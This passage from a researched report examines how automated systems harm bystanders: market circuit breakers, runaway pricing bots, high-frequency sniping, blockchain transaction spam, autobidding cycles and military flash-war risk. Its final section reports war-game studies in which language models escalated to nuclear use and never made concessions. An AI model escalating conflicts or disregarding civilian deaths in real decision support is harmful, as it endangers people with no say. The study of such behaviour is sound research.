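Pauses are a particular problem for these funds because arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price in line with the prices of the shares it holds. If some of those shares are not trading, arbitrageurs can't be sure what the fund is worth and can't protect themselves against a further fall. That morning the New York Stock Exchange, which opened shares partly by hand on volatile days, had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. Orders for exchange-traded products waiting near the market price were more than 90% below normal.

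Late openings cannot be the whole explanation, though. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, points out that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100, which held no shares listed in New York, traded at as large a discount as one tracking the S&P 500. Nadig also notes that 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows. The bands probably delayed the recovery in those cases.

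As in 2010, ordinary investors with stop-loss and other market orders were the most exposed. They could end up selling shares in a diversified fund for much less than those shares were worth.

The market-wide halt did not trigger because it relied on the official S&P 500 index, which was out of date. The index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened in New York, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the shares held by SPY were down 8% at their latest traded prices.

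### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its first market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that after the first pause, the index took only seven minutes to reach the second limit. On 7 January it hit both again, and the market closed for the day half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that same day.

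Individual investors dominate Chinese share trading, so the people shut out were mostly small savers. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to steady the market and that prices took longer to adjust to news because of them. Prices might have fallen as far without the halts, but the speed of the second fall suggests many investors were hurrying to sell before the market closed.

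### Why traders might sell before a halt

Once China's share index had fallen 7%, shareholders could not sell until the next trading day, so they had a good reason to sell when it was down 5% or 6%. This is known as the magnet effect, in which prices become more likely to reach a limit as they get closer to it. In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) had already made the theoretical argument that traders who expect a halt trade earlier, which can worsen the price swings the halt is meant to reduce.

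This can happen without panic. Chen and colleagues model a market of optimists and pessimists who all have the same information. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares, which is reasonable while they can sell quickly if prices fall. A halt removes that option, so they refuse to go into one holding shares bought with borrowed money. The market can then close only at a price the pessimists accept, however few of them there are.

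Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100 and own 90% of the wealth, while pessimists think it is worth $90. Without a circuit breaker, the price in the model is a weighted average of the two values, about $98.90. With one, the price must be $90 when trading halts, which is 9% lower. If the pessimists owned half the wealth, the price without the breaker would be $94.74, and the breaker would lower it by only 5%. In the model, then, a circuit breaker lowers the price most when pessimists own a small share of the wealth.

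Optimists can anticipate this, so they start selling before the market reaches the limit. The prospect of a halt can therefore raise the loop gain before trading stops.

When prices are moving fast, potential buyers cannot know what price their orders will get, and may stay out of the market. Greenwald and Stein (1991), in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, showed that this kind of uncertainty can cause a large surge in trading to push prices far from their proper level. A well-designed trading halt can help by giving traders time to see what others want to buy and sell.

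Which argument applies depends partly on why prices are falling. A pause can bring back buyers who have temporarily left the market, but if the news really is bad, the pause mostly delays the fall.

### Four halts in March 2020

The rebuilt market-wide halt first stopped trading as Covid-19 spread, when the S&P 500 fell 7% on four days within two weeks.

| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
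|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt but never reached the second limit at 13%. The exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities each time, and all the S&P 500 shares were trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The MWCB Working Group found that prices became less volatile after trading resumed and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. But its members were reviewing their own system and could not observe the same days without halts.

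*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tried to isolate the effect of trading halts with a comparison group. Immediately after trading resumed, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices were larger, which is bad for anyone who has to trade at that moment. But trading volume also rose, with more purchases of the shares that had fallen most, which gives some support to the idea that a pause brings buyers back.

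The same events were used as evidence in the dispute over the magnet effect, the idea that traders rush to sell before a limit is reached. The working group argued that there was no such effect, because the index had fallen past 7% without going on to fall 13%. This is a weak argument, since the question is whether traders rushed to sell before the first limit, at 7%. The index had fallen 6% on five days since 2013 and went on to fall 7% on four of them, but five days are too few to settle the question. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, tested the effect more directly and found in its data that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

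By contrast, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found evidence consistent with the magnet effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, the published version of the earlier study. They used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from its next limit (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As that distance shrank, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased. The magnet effect is hard to separate from the effect of the fall itself, however, because a market near its limit has usually just had very bad news.

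The evidence for a magnet effect in the United States is therefore mixed, and any effect in 2020 was too weak to push the index to the second limit. It is less clear whether the halts were needed. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the study, saw no obvious signs of a breakdown before the halts and thought the market would probably have been fine without them.

### Markets without a common halt

Cryptocurrency exchanges had no shared circuit breaker when prices plunged on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders had borrowed to increase their bets. When a borrower's collateral falls too low, an exchange's software closes the position, usually by selling. The sales push prices down and leave more borrowers without enough collateral, a feedback loop much like that of portfolio insurance in 1987.

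Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Some exchanges also closed other customers' profitable positions because the losing side could no longer pay. Customers who had used those positions to protect other holdings lost that protection when they most needed it. Although they had chosen a risky market, they had not taken out the loans that failed.

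A halt across all exchanges might have slowed the chain of forced sales, but nobody can say by how much. Stopping only one exchange could have been worse if traders had moved their selling to the others. In Subrahmanyam's model, some trading moves from the main market to a smaller one, and the smaller market becomes more volatile.

In European shares, by contrast, trading on other exchanges almost stopped when a share's main exchange paused it. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) studied halts in a sample of 10,000 securities over nine months of 2016. Other exchanges could stay open during a halt, but the selling did not simply move there, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. Anyone who had to sell on a smaller exchange would have found few buyers. Crypto traders may behave differently, because a coin has no main exchange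 whose price everyone waits for.

### Which features helped bystanders

The width of the limits made the clearest difference. China's limits were narrow for a market with large everyday swings, and only two percentage points separated a short pause from closure for the day. The 1997 halts in the United States had a similar fault. The first two US limits are now six points apart, and reaching the second brings only another 15-minute pause. Chen recommends setting limits in proportion to a market's normal swings, which would have meant wider limits in China than in the United States. If a magnet effect exists, prices will reach a new limit more often than they fell that far before it was set, so past data can be misleading.

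Limits can also be too wide, as in 2010, when the fall did not trigger a halt. One way to address this is to base halts on something other than the size of the fall. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds, in theory, that a halt based on volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one based on price alone.

Shorter pauses are probably better, although no episode shows the effect of length alone. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the market stays shut for the rest of the session after a halt, and the harmful effects are stronger earlier in the day, when more trading time remains. This fits China's experience, where the threat was losing a day of trading rather than 15 minutes.

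Coordination helped in March 2020 but was incomplete. Exchange staff joined a shared call before each halt, but the Chicago Mercantile Exchange still had to stop its futures by hand. It did so about a minute late, and around 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The exchange also barred futures from falling more than 5% overnight, so on the mornings of three of the four halts their prices could not show how far shares were about to drop. It raised that limit to 7% in October 2020.

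Overnight share trading raises the same problem. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes the exchanges' proposal for temporary price bands between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., which would allow moves of 20% in either direction. Our $100 share could then trade as low as $80 if its last price that evening was $100. The bands would still rule out one-cent trades, but they would protect a small investor much less than during the day.

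How trading restarts matters as much as the pause. In 2015, some shares and funds paused again within a minute of reopening. *Traders, Start Your Engines*, by the US fund industry's trade body, ICI, blamed the exchanges' conflicting rules. Some exchanges returned waiting orders to brokers after a pause, while others kept them for the restart. In SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, head of the broker Convergex, complained that the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell often stayed out of the reopening auctions. An auction without them can produce a poor price that triggers another pause.

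Better auctions appear to reduce this risk. By 2020 some exchanges limited how far a fund's reopening price could be from its last price, and extended the auction if orders did not balance within that range. The MWCB Working Group found that exchange-traded products with this protection were less likely to pause again, both in the first five minutes and in the first half-hour. Nasdaq later adopted it. The Chicago exchange now restarts stock-index futures five minutes before shares, so investors have a current price to go by when the auctions open.

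## Pricing bots, speed races and bidding wars, 2011 to 2025

In the spring of 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Heer, 2011) quotes Eisen's account, in which Amazon had 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

The two sellers of new copies each let a program set the price. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) names them as profnath, which charged 99.83% of its rival's price, and bordeebook, which charged about 127% of profnath's. Undercutting a rival slightly is an ordinary way to win sales. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup.

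January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) gives the second multiplier more exactly, as 1.27059. One full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268,

a rise of 26.8%. Ten cycles take profnath's price from $1.73 million to about $18.7 million and bordeebook's to $23.7 million. Eisen watched from 8 April until the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, so the programs were probably updating about once a day. With profnath's rule fixed, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% would have sent prices up without end, only more slowly.

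A price cap in either program would have stopped the climb. If bordeebook's program had been capped at $200, profnath's price would have stopped at $199.66. An alert to the seller when a new copy cost ten times the cheapest used one would also have worked. Starting from $106, profnath's price would have triggered the alert on the sixth cycle. In the end, a person noticed. AskWoody reports that profnath's price fell to $106.23 on 19 April and that bordeebook's soon followed, to $134.97.

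The episode probably did almost no harm. None of these accounts mentions a sale at the runaway prices, and used copies were cheap, though anyone who needed a new copy had to wait. Buyers were safe largely because the price was absurd. Two programs that settled on $150 for a $100 book would have drawn no attention and cost every buyer an extra $50. Price collusion between AI agents, which a later section covers, is therefore the greater worry.

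### Races on the stock exchange

Fast traders impose a cost on other investors that is just as hard to notice, because each loss is tiny and no price moves far enough to trigger a halt. The losses arise when news makes a firm's posted offers to buy or sell shares out of date. If share-index futures jump in Chicago, for example, the firm's offers to sell related shares in London are now too cheap. Rival algorithms race to buy at the old price while the firm's own algorithm races to cancel the offers. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping.

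Faster equipment does not protect the firm that posted the offer, because an exchange handles messages one at a time and one firm is always first. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) describes ten equally fast firms that see the same news. Nine of them try to snipe the offer posted by the tenth, which therefore loses the race nine times out of ten.

Ordinary market data do not show these races because they leave out failed attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. It counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share, at the same price and at almost the same moment, and some succeeded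 while others failed.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. Races made up about 22% of trading in these shares, although the average race was worth about £2.

The study calculated the cost of races by dividing the profits from them by the value of all trading outside them. The result was 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 50p on a £10,000 trade and £53,000 for a pension fund trading £1 billion. Investors in the sample paid just over 3 basis points to trade at the posted prices, so a market without sniping would be about 17% cheaper for them. The study estimated the sums at stake at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion for the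 worldwide figure. That figure is much less certain because it applies a pattern from nine weeks on one exchange to the rest of the world.

Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the sniping but posted only 42% of the offers that were sniped, so overall they took money from everyone else. Firms that expect to be sniped post worse prices to compensate, so investors who never entered a race also bear the cost. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that households need not worry about this cost in their savings decisions, but that it matters to large investors. Many of those manage other people's pensions. Firms also spend money competing for the $5 billion, on microwave links, undersea cables and space on the roofs of exchanges.

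### Trading in batches

Eric Budish, who co-wrote the study, had earlier proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for perhaps a fraction of a second, then match them all at a single price. A firm with an outdated offer would usually have time to cancel it, and being a millionth of a second faster would rarely matter. Markets Media's *Batch Auctions Combat HFT* reports Budish's claim that this turns competition on speed into competition on price.

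The best evidence comes from Taiwan's stock exchange, which moved the other way. It held an auction every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared its 100 largest shares with similar shares in South Korea, before and after the switch. The cost of trading against someone faster or better informed rose by 36.4%, as Budish's theory predicts. Other trading costs fell by 10.9%, perhaps because dealers could now adjust their holdings at any moment. Overall, investors paid 5.1% more to trade. Costs rose for the busiest shares, but the two effects cancelled out for the least traded ones.

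Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) presents the same switch as a success. It reports that the number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled and that investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year. Citadel Securities is a large high-speed trading firm, and its lower savings figure uses price swings over two minutes as a stand-in for the gap between buying and selling prices. Indriawan and colleagues estimated that gap from the orders left over after each auction and matched each share with a Korean one, so their result on costs deserves more weight. However, Citadel Securities counted offers at five price levels, and larger investors may have gained from those further from the best price. Both studies also have to separate the effects of the switch from those of the start of the pandemic.

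Very short auctions have also had mixed results. *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* (2023) linked them to less sniping, but also to fewer available buyers and sellers and less accurate prices. The exchange operator Cboe runs periodic auctions alongside continuous trading on one of its smaller US exchanges, so traders who profit from speed can stay in the continuous market. In a 2026 filing with the SEC, the exchange reported that the auctions needed improvement to attract users.

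Batch auctions might also soften crashes, though probably not at the short intervals Budish had in mind. Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, found that auctions one second apart would produce nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading, so the protection would have to come from longer intervals, which would make everyone wait longer to trade.

### Bidding for a place in the block

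Ethereum, a public ledger on which people trade digital tokens, has always added transactions in batches called blocks, which came about every 15 seconds in 2019. Batching did not end the contest to go first, because the transactions within a block still run one after another. Users attached a fee to each transaction, and the miners who built the blocks usually put the transactions with the highest fees first.

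In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) recorded the bidding that followed. The ledger keeps only the final transactions, so they ran six modified Ethereum computers for up to nine months to capture the other bids.

On 15 November 2018 someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably by mistake. A bot could make about $267 by buying the token at the normal price and selling it to this person. Two bots competed for the trade by bidding up the transaction fee, sending 85 bids between them in under 14 seconds. The contest was over after five bids, at more than five times the opening fee, but the bots kept bidding. By the end, they were offering a fee rate at which the winning trade would have lost money. The winner paid about $5. The loser's failed transaction also went into the block and cost its owner about $1.50.

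Daian and colleagues counted at least $6 million of revenue from such risk-free trades. The typical winner kept about 65% of what a trade brought in. The money often came from people who had made a typing error, which makes them closer to targets than bystanders. Some of them left messages asking the bot's owner for it back. One described being a single parent who hated their job, and another wrote that the money belonged to a whole village, though nobody can verify these stories.

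The bystanders are people who use the ledger for other purposes. Daian and colleagues warned that if the profits from ordering transactions grow large enough, miners can earn more by rewriting recent blocks than by adding new ones, which could undo payments that these bystanders thought were final. They calculated that the profits were already large enough, but they did not report an attack.

### When bots cannot see the orders

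Ethereum's bidding later moved into separate auctions for transaction order, held before a block joins the ledger. Most losing bids are dropped at that stage and no longer take up space in the block. Many newer and faster networks instead hid pending transactions, which stopped bots from jumping ahead of users but also kept them from seeing which trades were worth making. Because fees were around a cent, bot owners found it profitable to send a constant stream of transactions that check prices and trade only if there is a profit.

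Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* measured this spam on several networks built on Ethereum. (MEV is the profit available from controlling the order of transactions.) The report counted a transaction as spam if it checked token prices at least four times and moved no tokens. On OP Mainnet, one of these networks, spam used about 57% of computing capacity and paid about 9% of fees. One bot on Base, another of the networks, made roughly 350 failed attempts for every success, and the successful trade shown in the report earned 12 cents. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base raised its throughput by nearly three-quarters, and spam took up almost all of the increase.

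Other users pay higher fees. The fees are still low, but Flashbots argues that they price out uses that need very cheap transactions. Everyone who runs a computer on the network also has to process the failed attempts. Two operators were responsible for more than 80% of the spam on Base.

Flashbots develops auctions for transaction order, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. *Blockspace Under Pressure*, which summarizes research by the blockchain developer Category Labs and academic colleagues, found a lower share, about a quarter of capacity throughout 2025 on both Base and the similar network Arbitrum. The two studies cover different periods and samples, and Flashbots's figures for Base come from a time of frantic trading in joke currencies.

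A simplified version of the model in this research explains why cheap transactions attract so much spam. Suppose each block contains one opportunity worth R, at a random position, and bots send S transactions that cost c each and also land at random. The first one after the opportunity wins it. Each has a 1/(S + 1) chance, so its expected profit is

R/(S + 1) − c.

Bots keep adding transactions until this reaches zero, which happens when S = R/c − 1. If the opportunity is worth $1 and a transaction costs one cent, bots send 99 of them and at least 98 fail. At five cents per transaction, they send 19. The model assumes open competition, so the two dominant operators on Base may send fewer and keep some of the profit.

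### Charging for failure or selling the order

The obvious remedy is to raise c. Base introduced a minimum fee rate in December 2025 and then raised it in steps. Category Labs reports that spam fell from about 26% of capacity to below 9% over the following months, while other use held steady or grew. Trading conditions also changed over those months, but the result matches the model's prediction. An earlier cut in capacity, also meant to reduce spam, was less selective. Over the next 30 days, spam fell 34% and other use fell 24%.

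Monad, a newer network, charges for all the capacity a transaction reserves, even if some goes unused. This works as a fee for failed attempts, since spam transactions tend to reserve a lot and use little when they find no profit. But honest users who reserve too much also pay for the excess, and any minimum fee shuts out some people who would have paid a lower one.

Sorting transactions by fee can also reduce spam, because bots then have to pay more for early positions. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) finds that this works only when enough of the block's scarce space goes to high-paying early positions. If hardly any users bid for those positions, bots can buy them cheaply, and sorting may slightly increase spam.

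Flashbots instead proposes selling the order of transactions openly. Bots would run inside sealed hardware that lets them read pending transactions and trade after them, but not jump ahead or leak what they read. They would bid for a position rather than send hundreds of attempts. Flashbots reports that a similar system had run on Ethereum for several months, but gives no figure for how much spam it prevented. Users would also have to trust the hardware, and Flashbots concedes that the time an auction takes limits how fast a network can produce blocks.

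Flashbots and Category Labs disagree about how much of this is necessary. Flashbots expects spam to keep absorbing much of any new capacity. In Category Labs's model, spam's share rises at first and then levels off as users and capacity grow together. The fall in spam on Base suggests that a modest fee can reduce it substantially without a new auction.

### Bidding that never settles

Bidding can still be unstable in a better-designed auction. Online advertising often uses second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an ordinary bidder has no reason to bid more or less than the item is worth to them. But most advertisers now leave the bidding to a program with a target, such as getting as many sales as possible while spending no more than $2 on advertising per sale. The program raises all its bids while it is within the target and lowers them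 when it overspends.

Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, proved that two bidding programs settle into stable bids under fairly general conditions, but three may not. In their example, each of three programs usually wins one advertising slot and sets the price of another's. When the first raises its bids, the second pays more and has to lower its own. The third's slot then gets cheaper, so the third raises its bids. That makes the first's slot more expensive, and the first has to lower its bids. The same steps then repeat with raises and cuts swapped, and the cycle never ends. In simulations, five programs linked in a ring also cycled, while four settled with high and low bidders alternating.

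If winners pay their own bids instead, the programs always settle in this model. But the rule that scales all bids up or down together may no longer be the best strategy, so advertisers might switch to programs that behave differently. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) showed that second-price bidding can be chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until long-range prediction is impossible. Even two programs can become chaotic if they adjust their bids in large enough steps.

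Neither study measured harm to anyone. Websites that rely on advertising could see unstable income, but both papers analyse models in which the value of each slot never changes. The cycling programs in the 2024 model still meet their spending targets on average over time. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite earlier proofs about closely related programs, which show that the slots go to advertisers whose combined value for them is at least half the highest possible total, whether or not bidding settles. Unpredictable bidding therefore need not be disastrous, although the guarantee is weak because up to half the possible value could be lost.

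### The case for competing bots

Competition between bots also benefits outsiders. Aquilina and colleagues accept that electronic trading has made buying and selling shares much cheaper overall than it was on human trading floors. Arbitrage bots keep token prices on some blockchain exchanges in line with the wider market, which those exchanges cannot do by themselves. Even profnath's rule undercut bordeebook's price, and if bordeebook had used the same rule, the book would have become 0.34% cheaper with every cycle.

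In share trading, these gains are probably larger than the cost of the races, so banning fast algorithms would do more harm than good. But most of the fall in trading costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over millionths of a second. The competition also uses far more computation than the useful work needs. By Flashbots's estimate, a simple trade that brings two token prices into line takes about 200,000 units of computation, and bots on Base used about 130 million units for each one.

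It therefore makes sense to compare the same bots under different rules. On Base, a minimum fee removed most of the spam at little visible cost to other users. The case for batch auctions is weaker, since the Taiwanese evidence suggests an average gain of only about 5%, and none in the least traded shares. In both settings, the organisations that write the rules can profit from the contest between bots. Exchanges earn more when trading volume rises, as it did in Taiwan after the auctions ended. In Category Labs's model, spam never reduces the fees a network's operators collect, and the operators gain most from spam when users lose most.

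## Military escalation between automated systems, 2016 to 2026

Some researchers fear a flash war, in which opposing automated weapons attack and counterattack before their commanders can step in. One reason is that two opposing armies have no body above them that can change the rules, as an exchange or a marketplace usually can when trading bots or pricing programs cause trouble. The name comes from the flash crash of 2010. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, used the term as the title of one part of his book *Army of None* (2018).

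No flash war is known to have happened. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in a few conflicts, but not widely. The bystanders in a flash war would be civilians, including those in neighbouring countries, who have no say in how either side programs its weapons.

### From a false alarm to a battle

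Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine two countries that fear war is about to break out and have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software must react to signs of attack in a split second, because a swarm that waits may lose its drones before it can fire. The software might misidentify sunlight glinting off metal as a rocket flame and order a counterattack. The other swarm would then detect a real attack and return fire. From then on, both sides' sensors would be detecting real attacks, and neither side could easily tell that the fight had begun with a mistake.

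Two opposing governments might both prefer to have a person approve each shot. But the signal can take seconds to reach that person, who may then need minutes to decide, and a faster opponent could win first. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, who said in 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, but that it might have to reconsider if a rival did so. Trading firms stopped having people approve each order because they faced the same pressure to act faster.

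Testing offers limited protection because an army cannot rehearse against enemy software it has never seen. No one can halt both sides, the way the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted every trader when it stopped futures trading for five seconds in 2010. A government can switch off only its own weapons, and doing so during a fight would leave its forces exposed.

During the Cold War, people had time to doubt an alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Altmann and Sauer point out that missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Swarms already within range of each other would leave people almost no time to check an alarm.

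The argument relies heavily on analogy. Altmann and Sauer's examples of runaway algorithms are the 2010 crash and the $23.7 million book about flies. But a trading program can send orders all day, while a drone carries only a few weapons, so a fight between swarms might end within minutes. Both governments would still have losses, and each would have to decide whether the other had attacked on purpose. That decision could matter more to civilians than the first exchange of fire.

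The danger is greatest between nuclear powers. Altmann and Sauer warn that swarms could threaten missile submarines and nuclear command systems. Even if such an attack were unlikely to succeed, the possibility would make both sides more nervous. They also accept that this kind of escalation requires both sides to have autonomous weapons.

### A war game with imagined machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game at RAND, a US research institute. Human players managed a fictional future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended.

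The players also raised or lowered their weapons' level of autonomy to signal resolve, much as a government might put its troops on alert. This adds a motive to Altmann and Sauer's account, since a country might hand control to machines as a threat even when it does not need their speed.

The organisers of such a game decide how its imaginary weapons behave. One game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended further games with other scenarios.

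### Language models in command

Language models later made it possible to run many war games without human players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each lead an invented country. Over 14 simulated days, each copy chose from 27 types of action, from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. The countries tended to build up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

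These models are now several generations old, and their behaviour depended partly on the instructions they were given. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused the war game from an earlier study and made two simple changes that required no technical work on the model, and escalation fell substantially. This is encouraging for an army that sets up its own system carefully, but the army cannot control how an opponent sets up theirs.

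In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

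The game also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible learned that it was an accident.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, usually the smaller tactical kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself. Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself.

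| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. In GPT-5.2's two cases, an accident pushed a lesser action to the top of the scale. (Some of the paper's footnotes describe these as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text attributes them to accidents.)

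Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but never chose any in roughly 650 decisions.

Escalation also depended on which models were paired. In the same scenario about protecting an ally, Claude and Gemini reached the threat of all-out nuclear attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Testing one model by itself would therefore be a poor guide to how dangerous a confrontation might become.

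GPT-5.2 escalated much further when the game had a deadline. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out war is 1,000. It won none of its four open-ended games against other models but six of its eight games with deadlines. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

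### What the scoring rewarded

In Payne's game, the side that took the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a side that made a concession while the other attacked lost ground. A side won outright by getting five points ahead. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not include civilian deaths, so a model could win a war that killed most of the people it was supposed to protect.

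The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the attacking side was told that its opportunity might not come again. One of the two leaders had a written profile that included a high tolerance for risk.

Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same instructions and that each played both leaders. This is good evidence that the models have different tendencies, but weaker evidence that they would escalate as much under other rules, because all three faced the same scoring. A version that deducted points for civilian deaths would test this directly.

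The game also differs from any likely use of these models. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models decide on nuclear attacks, though armies already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. A model that recognises it is playing a game may take risks it would advise against in a real crisis. All three models now have more capable successors. The sample of 21 games is too small for precise estimates.

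The experiment did not test speed, and the models escalated even though they wrote an average of more than a thousand words of reasoning per decision. Slowing machines down would help with misread signals, but it would not stop a system whose reasoning favors escalation.

People escalate too, and Payne ran no human teams for comparison. He cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but Payne warns that this may be partly due to luck.

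### Whether AI could prevent mistakes

Human commanders have killed many bystanders by misreading signals. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, after the crew mistook it for an attacking fighter. They believed the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's computer recorded it climbing. A system that forced the crew to check that data might have saved the passengers.

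Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, similarly argue that AI could strengthen deterrence in space conflicts by helping leaders assess threats faster and better. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that machines feel no fear and can risk holding their fire, since losing a drone is much easier to accept than losing a crew.

James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, objects even to systems that only advise, because he thinks they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. *Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a related fear that planners will rely on recommendations that they cannot inspect and that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

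The time that AI saves helps an aircraft's passengers only if commanders use it to check the target. If software identifies an aircraft in one second instead of sixty, a commander can spend the other 59 seconds checking the result, or can fire 59 seconds sooner. A fast opponent pushes commanders to fire sooner, so the benefits are likely to be greatest in early warning and weakest in close combat.

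### Human control, hotlines and rules for incidents

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and it leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that leaders receive. A state might have reasons to refuse even this limited commitment. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by an automated system, because leaders have less power to back down.

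Hotlines let leaders explain themselves. Washington and Moscow set up theirs after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A call cannot stop an exchange between automated systems that lasts a few seconds, but it could stop the retaliation that follows, provided the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

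In 2021, the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement to set rules for encounters involving autonomous systems. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea. It could require drones to keep a minimum distance from the other side's forces or to signal that no person is aboard. Each side could see whether the other's drones kept their distance without inspecting any software.

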